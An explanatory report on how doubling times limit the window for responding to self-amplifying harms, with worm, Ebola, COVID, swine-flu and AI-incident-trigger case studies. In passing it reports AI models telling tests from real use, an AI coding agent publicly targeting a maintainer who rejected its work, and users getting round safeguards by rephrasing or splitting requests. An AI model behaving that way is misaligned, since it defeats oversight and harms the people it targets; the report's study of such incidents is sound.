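If the harm doubles every 30 days, it passes the limit more than six months after the alarm, but if it doubles every day, it does so in less than two days. In the faster case, there are 25,600 cases by the time the team starts work. These produce about 17,700 new cases a day, while the team can remove 500 a day.

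Faster growth shortens the time between detection and loss of control in two ways. Cutting the doubling time from 30 days to three would by itself reduce the 203 days to about 20. It also lowers the control limit to a tenth of what it was, which removes 3.3 of the doublings, or another ten days.

With these numbers, the team can no longer respond in time once the doubling time falls to about 2.3 days. Zhou and Freeman's projection that small AI models on cheap devices could double "within days" is too imprecise to show whether they would double faster or slower than that. If a harm doubles faster than about every 6.7 hours, its control limit is below 200 cases, so the team loses control before the alarm goes off and even an instant response would fail.

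Using up the whole window makes the response take much longer. In the three-day case, a team that starts as early as it can faces about 1,000 cases and clears them in less than three days. If officials hesitate for three days first, the team faces about 2,000 cases and needs nearly 12 days.

### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes steady growth, a constant delay and a control limit that responders know, but none of these assumptions is reliable in a real emergency.

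An error in the doubling time matters most, because it affects both the limit and the length of each doubling. Suppose planners in the three-day case assumed a doubling time of six days, an error about as large as the gap Pellis and colleagues describe between early estimates and European data for COVID-19. The planners would expect a window of almost 20 days but get 3.3. If the true doubling time were two days, the window would be negative.

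Chance also affects how quickly a harm grows while it is small. For *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red 100 times. After four hours, it had infected 55 per cent of vulnerable computers on average. In 95 of the 100 runs, it had infected at most 80 per cent by then. The worm was the same each time, but in some runs it happened to find its first victims sooner.

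Responders may not know their control limit until they pass it. If the limit is half of what they think, they lose one doubling time, which in the three-day case is nearly the whole window. The delay can also grow during the emergency, for example if the worm disrupts the network that responders need.

The formula applies only to responses that can run out of capacity. If a company can switch off the one service a harm depends on, waiting increases the damage but does not lead to loss of control.

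### What buys the most time

Detecting the harm at half the size gives the team one more doubling time before it loses control, and so does doubling the number of cases the team can remove. Starting the response a day sooner gives the team one more day, however fast the harm grows. Which improvement helps most therefore depends on the doubling time.

| Change | Window at T = 30 days | Window at T = 3 days | Window at T = 1 day |
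|---|---|---|---|
| None | 196 days | 3.3 days | −5.1 days |
| Detection at 100 cases, or 1,000 removals a day | 226 days | 6.3 days | −4.1 days |
| Detection at 20 cases, or 5,000 removals a day | 295 days | 13.3 days | −1.8 days |
| Delay of 3.5 days | 199 days | 6.8 days | −1.6 days |
| Delay of one day | 202 days | 9.3 days | 0.9 days |

The delay hardly matters for the slow harm. Doubling the staff gains 30 days, more than four times as much as eliminating the delay. When the harm doubles every three days, halving the delay gains slightly more time than halving the threshold or doubling the staff, so a planner would choose by cost.

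For the fast harm, starting the response sooner looks like the only realistic way to open the window. Increasing capacity alone would require the team to remove about 18,000 cases a day instead of 500. Improving detection alone would require the monitoring system to find the harm at five or six cases, when few alarms can distinguish it from noise. Starting within a day is also hard, but an organisation can prepare for it by deciding beforehand who may act and keeping the tools ready.

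Detecting the harm at 100 cases instead of 200 lengthens the window as much as doubling the response team's capacity, and it also leaves the team half as many cases to clear when it starts. But a more sensitive alarm produces more false alarms, and people who have answered many of them may be slower to answer a real one.

### The Slammer worm

The response window for the SQL Slammer worm of 2003 was far below zero. The worm began infecting computers shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. They recorded about 75,000 infected addresses, which they regarded as a minimum. At the initial rate, a worm would spread from one machine to 75,000 in about two minutes and 20 seconds.

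The real worm took longer because its copies competed for bandwidth. After about three minutes they were sending 55 million probes a second, and large parts of the network had no capacity for more traffic.

People reacted quickly by ordinary standards, and many sites were blocking the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour. Suppose, very generously, that someone detected the first infection and that control was lost only when 90 per cent of all vulnerable machines were infected. Slammer reached that level within ten minutes, so with a response delay of an hour, the window was about minus 50 minutes. The filters relieved the congested networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected.

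This worm was also easy to filter because it sent all its packets to a port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that few essential services used. Moore, Paxson and colleagues point out that if it had used the port for ordinary web pages, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm did.

Extra staff or better sensors could not have made a manual response fast enough. When 750 machines were infected, about 1 per cent of the total, responders would have had to clean some 61 machines a second to keep the number from rising. The growth detector that Zou and colleagues simulated would have recognised the worm after 45 seconds, but that would not have helped someone who needed an hour to respond. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, concludes that defences against such worms must detect and respond automatically.

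Code Red, in 2001, had a measured doubling time of about 37 minutes, roughly 260 times slower than Slammer, but it still infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours. Based on that outbreak, Moore and colleagues judged in *Internet Quarantine* that human administrators could not routinely intervene in less than 24 hours. Even this slower worm therefore spread before people could be relied on to respond.

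By July 2002, six months before Slammer started, Microsoft had released a patch for the vulnerability the worm exploited, so administrators had plenty of time to install it. They did not need to detect an attack first or act quickly, and the worm could not infect any machine that had the patch.

### Ebola and the cost of a month

Ebola in West Africa doubled about 200,000 times more slowly than Slammer. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) put the doubling time at 15 to 20 days in Liberia and 30 to 40 in Sierra Leone. Its spreadsheet model, built at the CDC, the American public health agency, followed patients from infection through incubation and illness to recovery or death. In the model, the epidemic shrank once about 70 per cent of patients were in treatment units, or isolated elsewhere with safe burial for those who died.

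In the model, the share of patients in treatment units rose from 10 to 70 per cent over 90 days, and only the starting date varied, to show the effect of delay. When the increase began on 23 September 2014, the epidemic peaked at 1,335 new cases a day. When it began on 23 October, the peak was 4,178. When it began on 22 November, new cases reached 10,184 a day by 20 January 2015, the last date in the model, so the eventual peak may have been higher.

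Each month of delay roughly tripled the peak. Doubling explains most of that increase, since cases that double every 20 days multiply by 2.8 in 30 days.

The epidemic still ended in all these scenarios. The model had no control limit, because the share of patients in treatment units rose to 70 per cent however many patients there were. Meltzer and colleagues acknowledged that they had left out the logistics. Three times as many patients need about three times as many beds. If the supply of beds had been fixed, a month's delay could have led to a loss of control as well as more deaths.

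In a much more famous projection, the same study estimated that if nothing changed, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) puts the final count for the whole epidemic, including Guinea, at 28,610. The uncorrected projection, which is the fair comparison, was 19 times the final count.

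The model did well over short periods. When Meltzer and colleagues compared it with reported cases 11 to 16 days after the end of their data, it was 9 per cent too high for Liberia and 8 per cent too low for Sierra Leone. The problem was extending the curve to January, which took the projection from 8,000 cases at the end of September to 550,000 in 112 days, or six doublings. If the doubling time had lengthened to 30 days in October, the same calculation would have given about 106,000.

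The gap arose partly because people acted. The projection described what would happen without further intervention, and the CDC's modellers meant it as a worst case. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* (Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, 2016) reports that American officials recommended a rapid increase in aid partly because of the estimates, and that ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion by March 2015. In *Questions and Answers* (2015), the CDC attributed its much lower new estimates to more patients in hospital, better isolation at home and safer burials. If a forecast prompts people to prevent what it describes, it will look wrong afterwards, but this is not a fault in the forecast.

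But aid cannot fully explain the slowdown. Chowell and colleagues found that cases in the Guinean district of Guéckédou, where the epidemic probably began, were already growing more slowly than exponentially by April 2014, before any large-scale intervention. Ebola spread mostly within households and extended families, so each chain of transmission soon ran short of new people to infect, and frightened people changed their behaviour. The national curve looked exponential because it combined local outbreaks that had started at different times. The district figures showing this became public only in November, after the worst of the epidemic had passed.

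*The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* helps separate the two explanations. Its simulations of one Liberian county included the extra treatment beds the county received but no change in residents' behavior. When fitted to the cases from June and July, they greatly overestimated the outbreak. The model fitted well once the researchers included growing awareness of the disease, so the extra beds evidently did not stop the epidemic there on their own.

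The overshoot was typical. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien and colleagues) reviewed 66 modelling studies and found that most forecasts were too high. This error is on the safe side when estimating the response window, because slowing growth leaves more time than the formula gives. But a responder who repeatedly predicts disasters that do not happen will find it harder to raise money for the next one.

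### Coronavirus measures one or two weeks earlier

Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) estimated the effect of delay in the United States' response to COVID-19. They fitted a model to case counts, deaths and data on people's movements, then simulated the spring again with the authorities' measures moved to earlier dates. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *COVID-19 Projections* gives the published results for the period up to 3 May.

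| Measures begin | Fewer cases, United States | Fewer deaths, United States | Fewer cases, New York area | Fewer deaths, New York area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 53% | 49% | 73% | 78% |
| Two weeks earlier | 91% | 91% | 97% | 97% |

In absolute numbers, one week would have prevented about 32,000 deaths nationally and two weeks about 59,000.

If growth were steadily exponential, each week of earlier action would divide total cases by the same factor. In the national figures, the first week divides cases by about two and the second by about five, so no single doubling time fits both. An English study, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, fits steady exponential growth much better. It found 74 per cent fewer cases with measures one week earlier and 93 per cent fewer with two, and both figures correspond to a doubling time of about 3.6 days.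 It also estimated that acting a week earlier could have shortened the full lockdown from 69 days to 35, so a late start may prolong the restrictions that people were hoping to avoid.

These numbers are less certain than they look, and models disagree about how many deaths locking down a week earlier would have prevented. The English study estimated 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June 2020, while the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), cited modelling that gave about 23,000 by 1 July. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson objected that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact, as GB News reported in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. They are right that nobody can observe what would have happened under an earlier lockdown, but that alone does not make the estimate too high.

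The American study drew more specific criticism. A review from Johns Hopkins University, *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, said that it lumped all the measures together, making it hard to tell which mattered, and that its results apply mainly to dense cities. The Columbia researchers themselves called their assumptions idealised. In early March officials were uncertain and worried about the economy, and the public might not have complied as well before the danger was visible.

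That last point is the most damaging. People stay at home partly because they hear of deaths nearby, but a model that shifts their caution two weeks earlier assumes they would have been just as cautious when there had been few deaths. It could therefore overestimate the benefit of acting earlier for the same reason that the Ebola projection was too high, which is that behaviour responds to the size of the outbreak.

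Such studies also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. If a modeller assumes exponential growth and measures that work equally well on any date, a 2^(7/T)-fold saving for each week of earlier action follows almost automatically. Data from real regions offer an imperfect check. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that timing had only a modest effect overall on how long regions took to reach their peak, but a fairly strong one among those that acted late. This result concerns the time to the peak rather than deaths, so it does not refute the models, but it is consistent with there being a date after which the same order achieves much less.

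### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a similar problem for whole technologies long before these models. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, factories, laws, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

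As a self-amplifying harm grows, people learn more about it but become less able to change it. The response window is the period, if there is one, when they know enough to act and still can. It starts when the harm reaches the detection threshold and ends when it reaches the control limit.

Entrenchment, however, need not be exponential. Suppose that a technology becomes too costly to withdraw once 2,160 hospitals depend on it, that people recognise its harm when 200 do, and that 100 more adopt it every year. Regulators would then have almost 20 years to act. If the number of hospitals using it doubled every year instead, regulators would have less than three and a half years. Applying the logarithmic formula to a technology that spreads linearly would therefore make the problem look far more urgent than it is.

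Sometimes control is lost in a single step, as when a company publishes a downloadable AI model. There is no growth to measure between the stage when control is easy and the stage when it is hard, so the company has to make its decision before release.

The two cases also differ in what is unknown. A security centre watching for worms knows what kind of harm to look for, and a more sensitive monitor helps it find that harm sooner. Collingridge was concerned with harms that nobody had thought of, and no monitor helps with those until someone knows what to measure.

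Entrenched harms also usually remain reversible. Leaded petrol went on sale in the 1920s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. That was very late, but the remedy still worked, because the task had not been doubling every few days. A team that can remove 500 cases a day cannot catch up by persisting when it faces 25,600 cases and the number doubles daily.

Because people cannot foresee every harm, Collingridge recommended choices that they can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. When a harm grows fast, people must first slow it to have time for the correction. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* points out that holding a measure in reserve while learning more can be the best plan for some epidemics, but that a fast epidemic leaves effectively no time to learn before a decision is needed. People can then wait for better information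 only after other measures have suppressed the spread.

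## When a weak signal justifies action

A *weak signal* is early evidence of a possible emergency that either has a more likely innocent explanation or is too sparse to be conclusive. For example, an unexplained login on a company's server could be the first trace of a worm, but it is far more likely to be an employee with a new laptop. The company couldn't get any work done if it shut down its network after every odd login, but if it ignored them all, it might not notice a worm until it had spread too far to clean up.

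### The argument for acting early

The argument for acting on weak signals has three premises:

- The harm may be self-amplifying.
- Clear evidence will come only when the harm is near the control limit or past it.
- Early measures are cheap compared with late ones.

If all this is true, the argument goes, people should act before the evidence is clear.

Almost any harm *may* be self-amplifying, so that possibility means little without an estimate of how likely it is. The AI worm in Guan and colleagues' experiment, for example, spread roughly linearly at first. When growth is linear, responding late means more work but not necessarily a loss of control.

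Whether clear evidence comes too late depends on the doubling time. The response team in the earlier example, which needed seven days to get started, could take 196 days to confirm an alarm if the harm doubled every 30 days, but only 3.3 days if it doubled every three days. Confirmation can take several doublings. In the Code Red simulation, telling the worm from a harmless burst of traffic took three to four doublings after the first suspicion. If the harm doubles every three days, that takes 9 to 12 days, about three times as long as the team has.

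Acting early reduces the burden of some measures but not others. Cleaning 200 machines costs much less than cleaning 25,600. But switching off a service that hospitals use disrupts them just as much whether a worm has reached 20 machines or 20,000, and vaccinating a whole country costs as much before the first death as after it. People who act early also bear the burden after every false alarm, while people who wait bear it only in real emergencies.

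So the premises can all be true and early action can still be a bad idea, if false alarms are common enough.

### How likely the emergency has to be

Let p be the probability that the signal is real, C the cost of acting, and B the loss that acting avoids if the signal is real. (C is a cost here, not the control limit.) Acting costs C either way and avoids B with probability p, so the average gain is p × B − C. Acting is better than doing nothing when

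p > C / B

Suppose that one signal in 1,000 is real. A detector catches 90 per cent of the real ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 signals, this gives:

| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged signals are real, or about 1.8 per cent, even though the detector sounds reliable. If B is 20, a measure that costs 1 needs a probability of at least 5 per cent, so a flag does not justify it. A flag does justify a measure that costs 0.2, which needs a probability of only 1 per cent.

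This comparison holds only if the cheap measure works nearly as well as the expensive one. If the cheap measure avoided only half the loss, B would be 10, the threshold would be 2 per cent, and the flag would no longer be enough to justify action.

To apply the rule, people also have to put a number on p. The word "possible" is too vague, because people use it for chances of both one in ten and one in a million. If B is 1,000 times C, the first chance justifies acting and the second does not. B is the loss that the measure would avoid, so a measure that probably would not work has a much smaller B than the size of the catastrophe suggests. This matters for catastrophes as large as human extinction, where even a tiny p can seem to justify almost any cost.

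### The case for waiting

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but people can usually wait and decide later. The case for waiting is strong in the early stages of exponential growth.

Early doublings cause little of the total damage. A harm that doubles daily for 20 days has caused only a thousandth of its final damage by day 10. Meanwhile the evidence improves faster than the harm grows. Take the security centre that receives about 100 harmless reports a day, give or take 10, and suppose it has a flagged signal with a 1.8 per cent chance of being real. If it is real, the harm will add 16 reports on day 12 and 32 on day 15. A count of 116 on day 12 would raise the probability to about 6 per cent. A count of 132 on day 15 would by itself raise it from 1.8 to about 75 per cent, while an ordinary count of 100 that day would lower it to about 0.01 per cent. (This assumes that the centre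 knows how many reports to expect from a real harm, so in practice the evidence would be less clear.)

Waiting three days therefore allows only one small doubling and spares the centre most of its false alarms. Acting on the first flag would be wasteful as long as there is still time to respond later.

Waiting can be valuable if it allows time for a second check that is as good as the detector and independent of it. If that check also flags the signal, the probability rises from 1.8 to 24 per cent, which is enough to justify even the measure that costs 1. The table gives the average gain per flagged signal, in the same units as B, assuming that acting after the window closes achieves nothing.

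| Policy | Measure costing 0.2 | Measure costing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the first flag | 0.15 | −0.65 |
| Wait for the second check, window sure to stay open | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Wait, 50 per cent chance that the window closes first | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Wait, 90 per cent chance that the window closes first | 0.02 | −0.03 |

If the window for action is certain to stay open, waiting for the check doubles the gain from the cheap measure and makes the expensive one worthwhile. Taking the cheap measure at once is better only if the window has more than about a 48 per cent chance of closing during the check.

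The decision therefore depends on the *latest safe starting time*, the last moment at which responders can decide to act and still reverse the growth. This moment marks the end of the response window, and it is at least as hard to know as the doubling time it depends on. Suppose a team detects a harm at 200 cases and thinks that doubling times of two, three and six days are equally likely. Its window is then minus 1.3 days (meaning it has already closed), 3.3 days or 19.6 days. The average is about seven days, but a team that waited that long would be too late in two of the three scenarios.

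If the harm doubles every two days, the team's current response is too late even if it acts immediately, and it would need a different kind of measure, such as blocking new infections. The sensible deadline for the current response is 3.3 days, unless the team can rule out the three-day doubling time before then. Measuring the growth rate in that time may therefore be more useful than looking for further proof that the harm exists.

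### Responding in stages

Businesses face a similar problem when their markets change suddenly. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, Ansoff (1975) pointed out that most of the firms caught unprepared by the oil crisis of the 1970s had modern forecasting and planning systems. Such systems need fairly specific information, and by the time a firm has it, it may be too late to respond. Ansoff proposed that firms start with a small response to a vague threat and do more as the information becomes clearer. They would first become more aware of what was happening, then make themselves more flexible, and act directly only when they knew enough to choose an action.

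The security centre could increase its awareness by checking the logs of a few more companies. It could increase its flexibility by putting staff on call, testing the tools and agreeing who may disconnect a customer. Disconnecting a customer would be direct action.

Preparing also lets the team safely start its response later. If it cuts its response delay from seven days to one, it has six more days to find out whether the signal is real. The arguments for acting early and for waiting then both support preparing at once and holding back the expensive measure. However, this plan fails when the harm doubles so fast that even a prepared team has too little time to act. Ansoff's evidence about the oil crisis is evidence that planning systems failed, but it doesn't show that responding in stages would have worked.

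Governments have this problem with AI in general. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm.

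The evidence dilemma arises whenever the technology changes faster than researchers can study it, even if the harm is not self-amplifying. Exponential growth makes the dilemma worse by limiting how long a government can delay action. The risk of entrenchment counts toward C, because a rule that a government can easily repeal does less harm if the signal turns out to be false than one that stays in force for decades.

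Bengio and colleagues also report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests may miss dangerous capabilities. Suppose this cut the share of real signals that the detector catches from 90 to 45 per cent, while false flags stayed at 5 per cent. A flagged signal would then have only a 0.9 per cent chance of being real, too low to justify even the measure that costs 0.2. The danger would be just as large, but the detector would miss 55 of every 100 real signals instead of 10.

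AI companies have already acted on inconclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Under the C/B rule, adding safeguards has a lower C than withholding the models, but whether it was enough depends on how well the safeguards work. Some users still get around them by rephrasing a harmful request or splitting it into steps.

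### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In January 1976, swine flu broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One recruit died, 13 more were known to have fallen ill, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 had caught the virus. The virus resembled the 1918 flu virus, which had killed about half a million Americans, and hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies against it. Searches in the rest of New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad found no evidence that it was spreading between people elsewhere.

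*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) describes how officials then went, in five days, from calling a pandemic possible to forecasting one. On 10 March, a committee of experts agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most members privately put the chance between 2 and 20 per cent, but they did not give these figures at the meeting. David Sencer, the director of the CDC, then wrote a memorandum that called a pandemic "a strong possibility". On 15 March, the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

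The experts had also mostly been thinking about whether the virus would spread, not whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. If it had a 2 per cent chance of spreading, and a 2 per cent chance of being that deadly if it spread, the chance of a deadly pandemic would have been one in 2,500.

Mathews asked how likely a pandemic was, and his officials answered "unknown". He later told Neustadt and Fineberg that this had made the decision inevitable. No government could tell voters after a pandemic that it had done nothing because the probability was only 2 or 5 per cent. Without a number, Mathews also could not compare the probability with C/B.

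Later that month, President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole population, at a cost of about $135 million. Vaccination began on 1 October. By 16 December, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season, and the pandemic had not appeared. Officials stopped the campaign that day because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis. CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines* puts the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 cases. An account from the 2009 influenza pandemic, *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response*, mentions 25 reported deaths.

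#### Was it a bad bet?

A false alarm does not prove that acting was wrong. Neustadt and Fineberg estimated that the side effect killed about one in two million people vaccinated. Vaccinating all 213 million Americans would therefore have killed about 107. At a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic, the campaign would have saved more lives than it cost, on average, if it could prevent more than about 5,300 deaths once a pandemic came. At 20 per cent, it would have needed to prevent about 530. Against a virus like that of 1918, an effective vaccine could have done much better than that. (Officials did not know about the risk in March, so this is a test of the bet in hindsight.)

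The campaign may have been reasonable, then, compared with doing nothing, but it looks much worse compared with making the vaccine and storing it. Russell Alexander, a member of the expert committee, asked what evidence would make officials stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, but he got no answer. Stockpiling would have saved at most about a quarter of the estimated budget, since $100 million of it was for the vaccine, but it would have prevented all the cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

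The manufacturers had a real deadline, because they needed to order eggs to grow the vaccine in. Sencer wrote in his memorandum that the government had about two weeks to decide, and he treated manufacture and vaccination as a single decision. It was much less certain how late vaccination could safely start. CDC staff had rejected a stockpile because the vaccine took two weeks to give immunity. In that time the virus could spread through a city, and air travellers could carry it across the country. Sceptical state officials later told Neustadt and Fineberg that, with the vaccine in hand, they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak.

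The CDC's worry was more reasonable than the false alarm makes it seem. If cases had doubled every three days, one case would have become a million in two months, after about 20 doublings. A vaccine stockpile would have worked only if the virus spread more slowly than that, officials vaccinated much faster, or the first outbreak happened far away. But influenza does not always spread at full speed from the start. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) notes that in 1918 several months passed between an early outbreak at an army base in spring and widespread outbreaks in late summer. A proper discussion in March could at least have compared these possibilities.

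#### The lessons

In *Reflections*, the chapter of their book that draws the lessons, Neustadt and Fineberg recommend treating each part of a response as a separate decision with its own deadline. The government could have ordered the vaccine in March and made vaccination depend on a *trigger*, a condition fixed in advance that obliges someone to report, escalate or act. They suggest a second outbreak of a given size. (Some AI laws now set triggers for reporting incidents.)

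They also wanted experts to give probabilities, because two experts who give different numbers have to explain why. Many doctors disliked putting numbers on judgments they could not test in a laboratory. If the doctors refused, officials could at least ask what evidence would change the plan, and when. Nobody had settled this in March 1976, so officials did not treat months without a single new outbreak as a reason to reconsider.

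The most likely outcome was always that no pandemic would come. Neustadt and Fineberg think Sencer should have considered what that would do to the CDC's reputation, but he concentrated on the worst case. Planning only for the likely case would also be a mistake. In a later interview, the Bulletin of the World Health Organization's *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), Fineberg compared such threats to house fires. Someone who advises against buying fire insurance this year is giving bad advice, even though they will probably turn out to be right.

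Sencer, whom the next health secretary dismissed, defended the campaign 30 years later with Donald Millar, who had worked on it with him. They argued that doing too much is a smaller mistake than doing too little if people could die, and that $137 million was very little compared with the cost of a pandemic. This is a good argument for making the vaccine, but a weaker one for giving it to 40 million people before a second outbreak, because it leaves out the side effects and the loss of trust. Sencer and Millar themselves say the decision to begin vaccinating deserves serious debate.

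### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

Acting on weak signals does more harm if false alarms lead people to stop responding to warnings. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from weather warnings, and it is mixed.

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found little sign that false alarms had made them complacent. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared areas with different shares of false alarms, using casualties from 1986 onwards, and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. Casualties are a better measure than what people say they would do. But areas with more false alarms may also differ in other ways, and a statistical model can adjust only for differences that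 researchers have measured.

In an experiment at the University of Washington, LeClerc and Joslyn tested how false alarms affected people's willingness to take precautions. False alarms reduced compliance, PreventionWeb reports, and warnings worked best when they included a probability, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. This makes sense because a day without bad weather does not contradict a warning of a 20 per cent chance. However, people in an experiment do not have to leave their homes. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) also concludes that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time, and recommends that agencies be open with the public to reduce scepticism.

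The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. On 11 October, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after being vaccinated, apparently by coincidence, and several states suspended the campaign. Yet 2.4 million people got vaccinated that week, and 6.4 million in the second week of November. The weekly number fell to 2.3 million in the second week of December, but by then there was still no pandemic.

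*Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* describes lasting effects on people's willingness to seek vaccination and on their confidence in official decisions. Neustadt and Fineberg thought in 1978 that the effect on the general public was probably small and might even have been positive, since millions had heard of flu vaccination for the first time, but they added that nobody had good information. Doctors, journalists and politicians had clearly lost some confidence in the CDC. Because this false alarm came with a harmful side effect, it is hard to tell how much damage a false alarm without one would have done.

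Early action that works can also make the warning look like a false alarm, because the harm stays small. The Ebola projections looked far too high afterwards partly because they had helped to bring in aid. The swine flu vaccination campaign was not the reason that harm stayed small, since the virus had disappeared months before anyone outside the trials received the vaccine.

Even a small loss of trust matters when false alarms are frequent. The detector in the earlier example raises about 55 false alarms for every real signal it catches. Suppose each false alarm makes people 1 per cent less willing to cooperate, and their trust never recovers. By the time of the real emergency, cooperation will have fallen by about 43 per cent. If the loss avoided falls in proportion, from 20 to about 11.4, the measure costing 0.2 is justified only if the probability of a real emergency is at least 1.75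 per cent, up from 1 per cent. A flagged signal, at 1.8 per cent, is only just above that threshold.

Checking logs or putting staff on call doesn't require public cooperation, so false alarms at this stage don't reduce public trust, though they can still tire staff. Responders can therefore take these steps after a single flag and, if that leaves enough time to respond, wait for a second check to confirm the signal before warning the public.

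## Incident triggers and reporting deadlines measured against doubling times

Reporting a weak signal to an authority is far less disruptive than disconnecting customers, so even a small chance of a real emergency can justify a report. But a company may prefer to keep quiet, or may spend weeks deciding whether its evidence is good enough. A trigger sets in advance what the company must report, and a deadline limits how long it may take. Whether the report comes early enough depends on how fast the harm doubles.

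### Four kinds of trigger

A *confirmed-harm trigger* goes off once someone has suffered an injury or loss. A *size trigger* goes off when the number of cases passes a fixed level. A *rate-of-change trigger* goes off when cases rise abnormally compared with a baseline. An *event-type trigger* goes off whenever a listed event occurs, however small.

Suppose an AI worm starts on one machine and the number of infected machines doubles every three days. Each infected machine generates one report of suspicious activity a day at a security centre, which normally receives about 100 a day and raises an alarm at 130. One infection in 10,000 injures somebody, perhaps because the machine runs hospital equipment.

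| Trigger | Condition in the example | Day | Machines infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event type | Someone recognises an AI worm | 0 at the earliest | 1 |
| Rate of change | 30 more reports a day than usual | 15 | 30 |
| Size | 1,000 infected machines | 30 | 1,000 |
| Confirmed harm | First injury | 40 | 10,000 |

If the company then takes 15 days to report the injury, the authority hears about the worm on day 55, when it is on about 320,000 machines.

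Which trigger goes off first depends on the harm and on how the triggers are set. A size trigger set at ten machines would go off on day 10, and a harm that injured everyone it reached would set off a confirmed-harm trigger immediately. A confirmed-harm trigger causes few false alarms, but it goes off late when injuries are rare or slow to appear, or when nobody can prove what caused them.

A trigger based on the number of cases requires someone who can count them all. If four companies each see a quarter of the cases and don't share their counts, each company's count reaches the threshold two doublings after the total does.

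A rate-of-change trigger can go off while the harm is still small, but it needs regular data and a sensible baseline. A new product has no baseline, and a sudden rise may only mean the product has become popular.

Only an event-type trigger can go off at the first case. It fails if the event is not on the list of reportable events or if nobody recognises it. If the list is too broad, the authority gets more reports than it can read.

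### Ten incidents and eight criteria

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested whether such triggers catch the incidents they are meant for. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then checked ten incidents against the criteria in order.

An assessor first checks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is within scope. The assessor then escalates immediately in three cases, even if no harm is confirmed: an AI model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were removed from the developer's systems, or the developer lost control of a model. Otherwise, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and judges them together. The remaining criteria cover the type and severity of the harm,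 cross-border spread, irreversible damage that affects other countries, and near misses.

Five incidents led to escalation: a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, the Grok images, psychological harm among chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and a Russian-linked network of websites that planted propaganda in AI training data. Two others led to an alert, which means sharing information or offering help. In one, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database containing 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, an AI coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

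The other three cases did not qualify under Gomez and colleagues' framework. The first involved military targeting systems, which were out of scope. In the second, OpenAI had allegedly not told the authorities about violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, but AI had not caused the shooting. The third was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, and nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

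The ricin case shows how a framework can miss a weak signal. The framework lists help with such weapons for immediate escalation, but an assessor consults that list only after deciding that AI was a cause. Early in an emergency, people may not know whether it was. The criterion allows for different levels of confidence, so requiring less confidence for the most dangerous events might solve the problem.

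### Why triggers miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that lead authorities to miss incidents. The most important for a fast-growing harm is waiting until the harm is confirmed. A developer may see that someone has stolen its model's weights but be unable to see what the thief does with them. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that the chance to intervene may have passed by the time anyone confirms the harm. They would escalate without confirmation if the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results.

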